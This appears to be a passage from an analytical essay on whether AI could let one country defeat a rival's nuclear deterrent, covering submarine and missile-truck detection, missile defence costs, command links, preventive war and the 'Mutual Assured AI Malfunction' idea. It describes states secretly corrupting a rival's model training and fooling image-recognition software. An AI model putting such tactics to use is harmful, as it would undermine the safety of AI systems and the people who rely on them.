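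Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo, so it can detect even a silent submarine. But the submarine can hear the pulse from much farther away than the hunter can hear the echo. A hunter that uses active sonar in enemy waters reveals its position, while a country defending its own coast can use it freely.

AI can help sonar operators pick out a faint submarine from the noise of waves, ships and animals. *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar improves detection. Sanchez expects that improvement to be gradual and considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

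Sound weakens quickly with distance, which is one reason to expect gradual gains. If it spreads evenly in all directions, its strength falls with the square of the distance, so software that recognises a sound half as strong extends the detection range by only 41 per cent. Background noise can vary by much more than this factor of two. In the deep central part of the South China Sea, it can vary by a factor of 100 between winter and summer.

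False alarms also limit how sensitive the software can be. Suppose a sonar system makes a million checks an hour and wrongly reports a submarine in one check out of 100,000. Its operators will have ten false alarms an hour to investigate. If they make the system less sensitive, it will miss more real submarines. AI could improve this trade-off, but the defender can make it worse by playing a recording of a submarine through a loudspeaker. Russia is developing an underwater drone, the Surrogat, that its designers say can imitate a submarine and travel about 1,400 kilometres.

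### Finding all of them at once

American missile submarines patrol tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific. Russia and China keep theirs mostly in "bastions", areas near their own coasts that their ships, aircraft and mines can defend. The bastions are much smaller, but an enemy has to enter dangerous waters to search them.

Stefanick works through an example in which the United States searches for five submarines in a bastion of 3 million square kilometres. Each submarine stays in its own fifth of the area, and the United States knows the boundaries. It sends two attack submarines into each fifth. These attack submarines travel at 10 kilometres an hour and detect everything within 10 kilometres on either side. Each pair would cover its fifth in 1,500 hours, or about 63 days.

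If the missile submarines stayed still, the search would then be over. But a moving submarine can slip into water that the hunters have already searched. The chance of finding it within t days is about:

1 − e^(−t/63)

After 180 days the hunters have a 95 per cent chance of having found any given submarine and a 77 per cent chance of having found all five. After 60 days the chance of having found all five is about 10 per cent.

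If AI extended the detection range by 41 per cent, the chance of finding all five within 60 days would rise from about 10 per cent to 23 per cent. Doubling the range would raise it to 45 per cent. But to have a 95 per cent chance of finding all five within a week, the Americans would have to search about 41 times as fast. With today's sonar, that would take about 410 attack submarines instead of ten. The US Navy had 50 in 2022, and would need many of them elsewhere in a war over Taiwan.

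The example also favours the hunters because it leaves out decoys, false alarms and the bastion's defences. If the defender's sensors find intruders three times as fast as an intruder finds missile submarines, the defender will find the intruder first 75 per cent of the time.

The hunters must also keep following each submarine until they have found the rest. To do this secretly, a hunter has to be quieter than its target and able to move faster without being heard. The defender can have its submarines pass over friendly sensors now and then, which would expose any hunter following them. CIA analysts in the Cold War called this "delousing".

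The United States followed Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War because its own submarines were far quieter. Admiral David Jeremiah, who had commanded the US Pacific Fleet, recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". This is good evidence that a capability edge can expose a rival's submarines. But the Soviet Union still had about 1,400 missile silos, and later Russian submarines became much quieter. In 2018 James Fanell, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, told Congress that the Navy could not count on finding China's submarines once a crisis had begun.

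### Satellites and underwater drones

A satellite can search a bastion without entering defended waters, and can also search the open ocean, where American submarines hide. Radar satellites might detect the waves a submarine makes at the surface. According to Fetter and Sankaran, a fast submarine near the surface makes waves 10 to 20 centimetres high, which a radar might pick up if its operators already knew where to look. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres makes no detectable waves. The Yellow Sea is at most 140 metres deep, so Chinese submarines there have less room to hide by diving.

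Lidar, which measures reflected laser light, does not depend on the submarine's speed. Pimpale puts its reach at about 200 metres below the surface and says China is working on extending it to 500. But thick cloud blocks laser light, and clouds cover 50 to 80 per cent of the sky over the Taiwan Strait.

Pimpale replies that the attacker can wait for a clear day. Waiting works much better against a few submarines than against many. If the sky above each submarine is clear 35 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the attacker could see five submarines at once on about two days a year, but ten on only about one day a century. Submarines in the same bastion often have the same weather, so the wait could be much shorter.

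Magnetic sensors are more strictly limited because the magnetic disturbance from a submarine's hull falls with the cube of distance, so a sensor 1,000 times as sensitive has only ten times the range. Ordinary sensors can detect a well-protected submarine at a few hundred metres, and the best quantum sensors might detect one at a few kilometres. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that American submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres while staying within missile range of Russia. Scanning that area once a day with sensors that reach 5 kilometres would take 10,000 flying drones or 100,000 underwater ones.

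Underwater drones could also follow submarines, but few could keep up for long. A Chinese study of a large drone with an improved power source estimated that it could travel 560 kilometres at 19 kilometres an hour, which would take about 30 hours, so drones would have to take over from one another. Stefanick assumes that they can signal across a distance of 10 kilometres, and calculates that covering 10 million square kilometres would take about 100,000 drones at sea, plus others in transit or under repair. A signal loud enough to travel that far might alert the submarine.

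Pimpale proposes combining these methods. Satellites would find the submarines, drones would follow them, and AI would merge weak evidence from every sensor. If satellites could guide the next drone, drones could be 100 kilometres apart instead of 10, and 1,000 could cover the area that otherwise needs 100,000. However, this reduction depends on satellites reliably finding slow, deep submarines, which nobody has publicly shown they can do.

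China has been building parts of such a network. Horowitz (2026) told a US congressional commission about China's underwater drones and "Transparent Oceans" initiative, but called his conclusions tentative because little information is public. The naval analyst Bryan Clark describes the spread of commercially available sensors on the seabed around narrow straits and in the South China Sea, where American submarines operate. He does not expect new sonar alone to make the oceans transparent.

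### Would faster research change the answer?

Pimpale accepts that no country can find all of another's submarines today, but disagrees with Stefanick and Sanchez, mainly about how much and how unevenly research will speed up. Stefanick expects American, Chinese and Russian sensors to improve in parallel over the next 20 years, and new technology to protect submarines more than it threatens them. Sensors and drones are easier to run near home, and defenders can collect years of recordings in their own waters to train AI. Pimpale replies that AI-assisted research may put one country many years ahead, and that it could build a useful surveillance network in two to four years.

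If research ran ten times as fast, Stefanick's 20 years of progress would take two years. At twice the normal pace, roughly what METR found for AI research at Anthropic, it would take ten. A forecast based on ordinary progress is therefore of little use if research accelerates as much as Aschenbrenner expects.

But several of Stefanick's reasons rest on physics that hasn't changed. Faster research can't stop clouds from blocking lasers or make magnetic fields weaken more slowly with distance. It could, however, improve the software that combines weak signals and make drones cheaper and more autonomous. Pimpale is most uncertain about whether AI would help much with mass production, which relies on knowledge that engineers often don't write down.

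The defender would have trouble responding with new submarines, which Pimpale expects to take at least five to seven years even with very advanced AI. It could deploy decoys, jammers and seabed sensors much sooner. These need less advanced technology than searching the whole ocean does, so a defender several years behind might still be able to protect some of its fleet.

A discovery in basic physics could overturn all these estimates. A submarine's reactor emits about 10¹⁸ neutrinos a second, and no shield can stop them. Almost all of them would also pass through a detector without being noticed, so detectors have to be huge. One of the best known uses 50,000 tons of water in an underground tank. Pimpale hopes that quantum effects could make detectors small enough to be useful, but nobody knows whether this is possible.

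In *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021), Rose Gottemoeller, a former US arms negotiator, argued that cheap sensors and AI analysis would reveal the mobile missiles and submarines of all the major nuclear powers in about 20 or 25 years. She had long doubted this would happen to submarines, but progress in quantum sensing made her less sure. Because the powers compete so closely, she expected their forces to become exposed at about the same time, and called the result "transparency parity".

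If Gottemoeller is right, the ability to find submarines would not give the leader a lasting advantage, since its own submarines would become visible too. This could still be very dangerous, because each country would have a reason to fire its missiles before losing them. She also expected risky gaps during the transition, when one country could see more than the others. The case for a decisive military advantage depends on such a gap lasting long enough for the leader to build everything else it needs for a strike on its rival's nuclear forces.

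### Tracking missile trucks

Missile trucks are easier to detect than submarines because they drive on land. In 2024 the company Planet could photograph a place about six times a day with its sharpest satellites, and it planned to reach 30. But ordinary cameras need daylight and a fairly clear sky, conditions that occur together over land about 30 per cent of the time. Fetter and Sankaran checked the 2021 weather at four American nuclear bases and found that a satellite could have seen all four at once less than 1 per cent of the time.

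Radar works at night and through clouds. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that 21 large radar satellites could watch a given area only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. Small radar satellites now cost $5–10 million each, compared with about $1 billion for each additional large one, but a small satellite covers only about a hundredth of the area. Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands of small satellites could provide continuous coverage. The United States is developing a satellite network to track moving vehicles and plans to begin launches in 2028.

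Missile trucks can evade satellites that pass only occasionally by driving between shelters when none is overhead. If a satellite passes every 30 minutes, a truck averaging 40 kilometres an hour can drive up to 20 kilometres to its next shelter between passes. With a pass every 2 minutes, the shelters can be no more than about 1.3 kilometres apart. Radar satellites view the ground at an angle, so mountains can also hide trucks in deep valleys.

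Pimpale considers tunnels the best defence. A tunnel of metal mesh over a road blocks radar, and adding a layer of cloth blocks cameras too. The attacker might then use lasers to detect exhaust fumes leaking through the walls, and the defender could seal the tunnel or use electric trucks. Pimpale thinks the defender could build the simpler defences within months, so the trucks would be most vulnerable before the defender realised it needed these defences.

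A tunnel also gives the attacker a fixed target. If one warhead could destroy trucks along 6 kilometres of road, fifty could cover a 300-kilometre tunnel, and the attacker wouldn't need to track the trucks inside. If the tunnel held ten trucks, that would be five warheads per truck.

Outside tunnels, missile trucks are hard to tell from other trucks. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that software that mistook only one ordinary vehicle in 10,000 for a missile truck could produce about 100 false targets for each real one. With 100 missile trucks on the road, that would be 10,000 false targets. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a missile truck that looked exactly like a common goods lorry. A modern version could go unrecognised even in very sharp pictures, although an attacker that watched continuously might follow each truck from its garrison.

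Software can also be wrong without its users realising. The US Air Force tested an AI program that had learned to recognise a missile from one angle. When the program had to find several missiles from a different angle, it was right about 25 per cent of the time but reported 90 per cent confidence. Researchers have also fooled image-recognition software with tiny changes to pictures, sometimes without knowing how the software worked. Fetter and Sankaran conclude that a capable country should be able to counter constant surveillance with camouflage and deception. They are unsure whether governments will trust these methods enough to avoid building more nuclear weapons.

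### From a location to a hit

Long-range ballistic missiles take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive, and a truck carrying a nuclear missile can keep driving in the meantime. At 40 kilometres an hour, it can travel 20 kilometres in 30 minutes. If it is on a single road and could have gone either way, the attacker has to cover 40 kilometres of road, which takes about seven warheads that each destroy trucks within 3 kilometres. If the truck can drive in any direction, the attacker has to cover a circle of about 1,260 square kilometres, which takes at least 44 of these warheads. Destroying 100 such trucks would take at least 4,400 warheads, while the United States had about 1,700 long-range warheads deployed in 2025.

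A slow submarine is easier to destroy once the attacker has located it. Pimpale estimates that a one-megaton nuclear depth charge can destroy a submarine 3.6 kilometres away. A submarine travelling at 9 kilometres an hour moves 4.5 kilometres in half an hour, so four such weapons could cover everywhere it might be. But if clouds had hidden it for the previous three hours, the attacker would need more than 75.

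AI could reduce the number of warheads needed by updating the target's position while the missile is in flight. American nuclear missiles can't receive such updates, because US planners have worried that an enemy could interfere with the updates or divert a warhead. Their warheads also can't change course after the missile releases them, about 10 minutes after launch. So even a leader that could follow every truck would need either thousands of warheads or a new kind of missile. It would have to develop, test and deploy that missile before the rival changed how it hid its forces.

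## Missile defence, nuclear command links and the cost of keeping up

An attacker that failed to find one submarine might still escape retaliation if it could shoot down the submarine's missiles, or if the crew never received an order to fire them. Pimpale thinks AI could make it possible to stop the few dozen missiles that might survive a first strike, but probably not an intact Russian or Chinese arsenal.

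### What it costs to stop a missile

The usual objection to missile defence is that a country can add missiles more cheaply than its enemy can add interceptors. In an example from Pimpale, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, a cost-exchange ratio of 10 to 1 against the defence. If AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missile still cost $1 million, the defence would spend 10 cents for each dollar the rival spent.

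In this example, interceptors become 100 times cheaper, but Pimpale forecasts only that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and produce by the mid-2030s. That would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile.

The evidence on labour costs doesn't clearly support even a tenfold saving. Pimpale looks at the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly. Research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales take another 21 to 22 per cent. If AI did all this work for free, costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. For a tenfold saving, AI would also have to cut the cost of building and launching the rockets by 68 to 80 per cent.

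Some of that is possible, because the price of bought-in parts also covers research. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 even though its components may cost only a few thousand. But concrete is harder to make cheaper, so while Pimpale expects the price of an American ground-based interceptor to fall from $70 million to about $3 million, its silo would still cost about $21 million. The total would fall less than fourfold, from $91 million to $24 million, unless several interceptors shared a silo.

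The example also assumes that only one side saves money. If AI made the leader's interceptors ten times cheaper and the rival's missiles five times cheaper, an interceptor would cost $1 million and a missile $200,000, leaving the defence at a 5 to 1 cost disadvantage. One-sided savings are more plausible against Russia, which has no significant AI industry, than against China, which is only months behind.

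### Three chances to intercept

A long-range missile passes through three phases, and each gives the defence a different problem:

| Phase | Time available | What helps the defence | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost (engines burning) | 3–5 minutes | The missile is easy to see and still carries all its warheads and decoys | The interceptor must already be nearby |
| Midcourse (coasting through space) | About 20 minutes | One base can protect a huge area | Decoys are hard to tell from warheads |
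| Terminal (re-entering the atmosphere) | Less than 30 seconds | Air slows the light decoys | Each battery protects only a small area |

The United States relies on 44 midcourse interceptors to protect its territory. Each has about a 55 per cent chance of hitting a warhead. Firing four at the same warhead raises the chance to 96 per cent if their failures are independent, but the 44 interceptors can then engage only 11 warheads. Even without decoys, there is a 37 per cent chance that at least one of the 11 gets through. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, cite an estimate that a single Russian submarine could launch 16 missiles with about 100 warheads.

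The real chance of a hit may be lower than 55 per cent. The United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defence over seven decades, but Lamb and Grego point out that none of its systems has shown it can intercept even one long-range missile under the conditions expected in a nuclear attack.

Decoys work in space because, with no air to slow it, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. Suppose a missile releases 5 warheads and 20 decoys that the defence can't tell from the warheads. Firing four interceptors at each object takes 100 interceptors. Even at $100,000 each, the lowest price in Pimpale's example, they cost $10 million, so the defence is again spending ten times as much as the attacker.

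Better software might tell warheads from decoys. Pimpale also suggests hitting each object with a laser pulse, which would push a light decoy slightly off course but hardly move a warhead. However, the software would need reliable data on the rival's decoys, and the rival could hide them or change how they behave in tests.

Several layers of defence can do much better than one. If 100 warheads face three layers that each stop 90 per cent, an average of 0.1 get through, and the chance that at least one gets through is about 10 per cent. But if decoys completely defeat the middle layer, the average rises to one warhead and the chance to about 63 per cent.

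### Why interceptors in orbit must cover the globe

Destroying a missile while its engines are burning avoids the problem of decoys, but a submarine may fire from the middle of an ocean, too far from any interceptor on land. The United States therefore wants to keep interceptors on satellites. These must orbit low, 300 to 500 kilometres up, to reach a missile in time. A satellite at that height can't stay above one place, so at any moment most of the interceptors are over the wrong part of the world.

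In *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026), the US Congressional Budget Office estimated what a national missile defence would require. Its system needs 7,800 satellites to fire at ten missiles launched at the same time, according to *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*, from the defence news site TWZ. If each missile needs two shots, 20 interceptors must be within reach, or about one in every 390. If the satellites were spread evenly around the Earth, each interceptor would have to reach about 650 kilometres.

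If the missile's engines burned for half as long, the interceptor could travel at most half as far. It would cover a quarter of the area, so the defence would need four times as many satellites. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Lair, Lewis and Stein, 2026) also treats burn time as a key factor, and estimates that a useful defence would need several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors.

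Firing many missiles from one place also uses up the interceptors within reach. Pimpale assumes that each additional missile fired this way requires 10,000 more interceptors in orbit, while CBO's figures imply 780. Wilkins (2026), in *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome*, cites an American Physical Society estimate of at least 1,600 for one modern solid-fuel missile and multiplies it by 750 Russian and Chinese missiles to get 1.2 million interceptors. This overestimates the number needed, because satellites out of reach of one launch site may be within reach of another, and because a first strike would leave far fewer than 750 missiles to intercept.

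Pimpale estimates that AI could bring the price of an interceptor in orbit down to about $200,000, half of it for the launch. At that price, the defender would have to spend $156 million by CBO's numbers, or $2 billion by Pimpale's, to counter each additional missile fired from the same place. The defender would therefore still spend far more than the attacker per added missile, but a rich country might be able to afford this if only a few missiles survived its first strike. Pimpale's 100,000 interceptors would cost $20 billion, about 2.5 per cent of annual US defence spending.

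CBO expects each satellite to cost $22 million, 110 times as much. It also expects satellites to last only five years, because the thin air at that height drags them down. The table shows what 100,000 of them would cost at three prices:

| Price per interceptor, including launch | Cost of 100,000 | Replacements each year |
|---|---|---|
| $22 million (CBO) | $2.2 trillion | $440 billion |
| $2.2 million (a tenfold saving) | $220 billion | $44 billion |
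| $200,000 (Pimpale) | $20 billion | $4 billion |

Cheaper rockets can't account for most of the difference, since launches make up less than 5 per cent of CBO's total. Pimpale starts from a 1988 estimate for Brilliant Pebbles, a similar American project that ended in 1993 without putting a working defence in orbit, and assumes large savings from AI and mass production. If CBO is right about today's price, the system would still be very expensive after a tenfold saving, but the United States could pay for it over several years.

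### Golden Dome

The United States is already trying to build such a defence. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the programme now known as Golden Dome, which is supposed to combine interceptors on land, at sea and in space. The Pentagon expects it to cost about $185 billion over ten years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) based its higher estimate, $1.2 trillion over 20 years, on the president's order because the Pentagon hasn't published a design, so the two figures may describe different systems as well as different periods.

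Even CBO's $1.2 trillion system could not stop a large Russian or Chinese attack. It might do better against a depleted arsenal, but it could intercept at most ten missiles in the boost phase. If one submarine quickly fired 16, the other layers would have to deal with the rest. In a 1991 test, a Soviet submarine launched 16 missiles in less than four minutes.

Golden Dome is at an early stage. The US Space Force has awarded 12 companies contracts worth up to $3.2 billion for orbital interceptors and wants to demonstrate the technology by 2028. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the first large tests checked software and the links between sensors and weapons. Lamb and Grego say the programme will first focus on protecting American leaders from a nuclear strike and defending the country against a small missile power such as North Korea. Protecting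 its leaders would help the United States retaliate after an attack, but would do little to help it disarm Russia or China.

Construction takes time even when the design is ready. Pimpale estimates that building an effective defence would take three to five years with enough help from AI. Engine problems delayed the next American ground-based interceptor by 18 months (Novelly, 2026, *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says*). AI might have found the fault sooner, but engineers would still have had to build and test the corrected engine.

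While the leader was building its missile defence, its rival could watch thousands of satellites go into orbit and respond with more warheads, better decoys or weapons that bypass missile defences. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to attack coastal cities. Pimpale thinks sonar and ordinary torpedoes could stop it, but the leader would have to build that defence as well.

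### Orders that never arrive

The leader would need fewer interceptors if it could stop the rival's surviving forces from receiving orders. Nuclear powers protect against this with redundancy. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that American nuclear command consists of more than 150 separate systems, including satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. Some countries also have bunkers about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit.

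Governments can also give instructions in advance. British missile submarines carry a sealed "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the captain opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. Cutting a submarine's communications would not guarantee that it held its fire, because the captain would treat silence from home as part of the evidence for such an attack.

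Russia reportedly still has a Soviet system called Perimeter for retaliating after its leaders are dead. Pimpale says it passes authority to officers in a bunker, who then decide whether to fire, though some accounts describe it as automatic. North Korea said in 2022 that an attack on its command system would lead to a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", according to the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy. An attacker would have to take that threat into account whether or not North Korea has built such a system.

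Delegating authority makes a country harder to disarm, but it also gives more people or machines the chance to start a war by mistake. Launch-on-warning, which means firing before the enemy's warheads arrive, can save missiles in silos without any new weapons. A defence sized for a few dozen surviving missiles would then face hundreds. But launch-on-warning could also start a war by mistake, because leaders have to trust warning systems that can be wrong. In 1980 the US national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was about to tell the president that hundreds of missiles were on their way when he learned in a second call that it was a false alarm.

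No major power has publicly ruled out launching on warning. An American official said in 1997 that the policy was to wait for detonations before retaliating, although American doctrine permits an earlier launch. Russia's 2024 policy allows it to use nuclear weapons if it has reliable information that a massive air or missile attack is crossing its border, and a Chinese military document describes firing before enemy warheads arrive. Nobody outside these governments knows what their leaders would do. Even a 1 per cent annual chance of launching by mistake would add up to about 18 per cent over 20 years.

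Interfering with a rival's command links could cause the launch it was meant to prevent. Suppose leaders in a crisis see a 1 per cent chance of attack on any given day, and then their warning radars fail. The radars fail by accident on 1 per cent of days, but would fail 90 per cent of the time if an attack were about to begin. The leaders should now put the chance of attack at about 48 per cent. If they can still send orders to some of their missiles, they have a strong reason to launch them before they lose that ability.

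The rival's leaders might reach the same conclusion about an intrusion meant only for spying, because they couldn't be sure of its purpose. The attacker also can't test its methods on the real network without risking discovery.

### Does a nuclear deterrent only buy time?

Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argue that AI probably won't end mutual deterrence. An attacker would have to defeat submarines, missile trucks, silos and command links almost simultaneously, without having rehearsed the full attack. The defender can still retaliate if only a few of its weapons survive, and many of its best countermeasures, such as decoys and nets over roads, don't require advanced AI.

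They also doubt that wealth or technology can replace the ability to disarm a rival. The United States and South Korea together have an economy about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but have had little success coercing North Korea on the matters it cares about most. Winter-Levy argues that if a country can still destroy cities, the outcome depends on which side will accept more risk, and a much weaker country may care more about the issue.

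Some American strategists think a first strike need not be complete. They think losing two cities instead of twenty would be a meaningful difference, so destroying 90 per cent of a rival's weapons could make American threats more believable. By that standard, even a leaky missile defence has value, but it would be a decisive military advantage only if the leader would accept the loss of those two cities.

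Winter-Levy and Lalwani's case depends on rivals adapting in time. They accept that very fast AI progress could open dangerous gaps, especially if rivals can't see the improvement. A rival would notice thousands of new interceptors, but it might not notice that the leader had found a much better way to analyse data the leader already collected. The leader might then locate more of the rival's weapons than the rival realised, although it would still need a way to destroy them all and stop any that it missed.

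*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* makes the opposing case that nuclear deterrents mainly buy time. It argues that deterrence survived the Cold War because new weapons arrived slowly enough for each side to respond. If the United States had suddenly obtained modern long-range missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, it would have been strongly tempted to strike. A country whose research and industry were far faster than its rival's could recreate that situation and keep improving until the rival could no longer respond.

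According to the essay, the United States probably couldn't undermine China's deterrent, because China has its own AI and could keep improving its forces. Small nuclear powers would be much easier to disarm. Russia has a large arsenal but little AI, and the essay predicts that its economy will become obsolete, eventually leaving the country vulnerable to political collapse, as the Soviet Union was.

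That would be a different kind of victory from disarming Russia. The Soviet Union collapsed with its nuclear weapons intact, and nobody used its collapse to conquer it. North Korea has survived for decades with an economy far smaller than its enemies'. A much richer leading country might dominate most of the world economy and still have to avoid threatening Russia's survival.

The two sides largely agree about the rivalry that matters most at present. Both think an American lead over China is unlikely to cancel China's deterrent while China can respond. They disagree about whether a country with almost no AI could keep up cheaply. Such a country could probably add decoys and warheads for some years, but if AI made the leader's weapons ten times cheaper every few years, the country would eventually need more decoys and warheads than it could afford.

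### Doubt and fear

An attacker may hold back even if its strike would have worked. Suppose a leader thinks losing several cities would be 200 times as bad as disarming the rival would be good. A strike then makes sense only if the chance of complete success is above 99.5 per cent. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons. Peacetime tests couldn't settle whether to believe it.

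A defender can't rely on the attacker having these doubts. If it sees even a small chance that its forces are becoming vulnerable, it may build more warheads, give its commanders more authority or prepare to launch on warning. Pimpale expects such changes to begin before the leader finishes building anything. The Modern War Institute suggests that uncertainty could discourage a first strike but also drive an arms race.

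Russia or China might fear Golden Dome enough to put more missiles on alert, even if the United States never trusted it enough to attack and rely on it to stop retaliation. The planned orbital interceptors do not yet exist, but if a country put its missiles on alert because of them, a false alarm there could still start a nuclear war.

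## What a rival can do before the lead is usable

The argument's sixth premise is that the rival does not act in time to stop the leader. Pimpale thinks the leader would need two to five years to prepare a disarming strike, and the rival's forces still work during that time. The rival can attack, sabotage the leader's AI, copy it, or rebuild its own forces so that the lead is worth less.

### Why a weakening country might attack first

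A country that expects to be helpless later has a reason to fight while it still can. Suppose it values its independence at 100. Fighting now gives it a 40 per cent chance of keeping it, which is worth 40. Waiting until its rival has built new weapons gives it a 10 per cent chance, worth 10. War is then the better choice unless the losses from fighting exceed 30 on the same scale.

Both countries would do better if the stronger one promised to leave the weaker one alone, because both would avoid the damage of a war. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), explained why such a promise can fail even when both governments understand each other perfectly. Once the stronger country has its new weapons, nobody can make it keep its word, and the weaker one knows this in advance. The weaker country attacks, even if it expects no invasion, because it fears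 the peace it would have to accept later, when the stronger side can demand anything short of what would provoke a war.

Waiting looks even worse once the losses from war are counted. If those losses are 20, fighting later would be worth 10 − 20 = −10 to the weaker side, so the stronger side could take everything without resistance. Fighting now would still be worth 40 − 20 = 20.

Fearon's condition for an attack is:

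δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rising country's chances of winning a war now and later, and c is the cost of war to the declining country. δ, which is between 0 and 1, measures how much the declining country cares about the next period compared with this one. If p₂ is no higher than p₁, the left side is negative and the declining country has no reason to attack, however small c is.

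German leaders in 1914 were more willing to risk war because they feared Russia's growing military power. But Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the war, and cites another political scientist, Jack Levy, who found that such fears are rarely enough on their own.

Nuclear weapons greatly increase the expected harm of a preventive war. If losing independence counts as a loss of 100 and a nuclear war would be ten times as bad, a 4 per cent chance of nuclear war adds an expected loss of 0.04 × 1,000 = 40, which cancels the whole value of fighting now.

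Nuclear weapons may also make a preventive war unnecessary. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, Fearon argued that AI is unlikely to let a country conquer a nuclear power. A threatened country could smuggle small nuclear devices into the leader's territory, hide weapons on the seabed, or keep missile submarines in a lake such as Baikal, where enemy submarines can't follow. If Fearon is right, p₂ stays close to p₁ and the weaker country gains little by striking early.

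But leaders might believe the opposite, and they act on their beliefs. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, thinks expectations about AGI matter more for stability than what it can do. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants discussed how the United States should respond if China reached AGI first. Their views on the first mover's advantage shaped how seriously they considered responses that could destabilise relations with China.

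A rival might trust the leader's promise if it could verify the promise. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests better lie detectors, or an AI that refuses to help its own government subjugate other countries. The rival would still have to make sure the leader had not trained a second AI without that refusal. Fearon mentions an older method, in which a rising state gives away part of the source of its new strength. An AI leader could share its models or chips, but that would give away its lead.

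### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

Sabotage is a cheaper way to stop a leader than war. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that rivals will sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI before it can succeed. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and his company makes the Hornet drone. Alexandr Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI.

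*Superintelligence Strategy* describes increasingly serious actions a state could take against a rival's AI project. It could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt the training of a model, then launch cyberattacks on power plants or cooling systems, and finally bomb data centres. If the threat of these attacks deters every state from trying for an AI monopoly, nobody has to carry them out.

The historical evidence for this prediction is mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war before it had a nuclear bomb, and that American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the 1960s. The United States did neither. States have mostly made preventive attacks on much weaker countries, as when Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025.

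A state also has to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that governments could miss a breakthrough or mistake ordinary work for one. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in a given year that a rival is close to a decisive advance, and that spies would notice 80 per cent of real advances but also raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the years without one. About 70 per cent of alarms would then be false, so a government that acted on every alarm would usually sabotage a project that posed no immediate threat.

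The right threshold is also hard to choose. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI has no line as clear as a nuclear attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives training a model with some advanced level of hacking ability as an example of a threshold, but hacking ability improves a little with every model. A government that tolerated the last improvement will find it hard to explain why the next one justifies an attack. If the limit is exact, Mueller notes, a rival can safely go right up to it.

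Secrecy protects the saboteur from retaliation but makes sabotage a weaker deterrent. A missile strike on an American data centre would leave little doubt about who was responsible, but a corrupted training run might look like a programming error, and the leader would fix it and start again. To deter further work, the saboteur would have to let the leader know what had happened and why, which would invite retaliation.

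A small attack is much less likely to stop a project that spreads its computing across many sites than one that depends on a single giant site. Suppose the leader spreads a 90-day training run across 20 data centres and saboteurs disable five of them on the first day. The other 15 finish the job in 120 days, so the attack takes 30 days off an eight-month lead. The saboteurs would have to succeed about eight times to erase the lead, and after the first attack the leader would be looking for them.

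*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* observes that for the sabotage scheme to work, AI projects must be secure enough to keep their models away from terrorists, yet open enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage the projects. A leader has strong reason to tighten its security enough to keep those governments out too.

If secret sabotage fails, the rival may have to choose between giving up and attacking openly. Destroying data centres would be a major escalation between the United States and China, and most past sabotage took place during wars. The two governments could also disagree about how serious an attack was. For example, the attacker might regard hacking a power station as a limited warning, while the victim might see it as an attack on its population.

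Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments reduce these dangers by agreeing in advance on what each kind of action means and by allowing inspections. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. They think governments will be tempted to sabotage threatening projects whether or not anyone endorses doing so, and that it is therefore better to make the threats predictable.

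That is a good reason to expect attempts at sabotage, but it doesn't make them likely to succeed. Inspections would help with false alarms, but a country that agreed to thorough ones might also accept limits on its AI without any threat of attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favors that approach, proposing mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats.

### The Manhattan Trap

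Katzke and Futerman argue that the belief that makes an AI race attractive also gives countries that are behind a reason to attack. If the first country to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, every other country should see the project as a threat to its survival. A rival might then see a limited attack on the leader's data centres as less risky than letting the leader finish.

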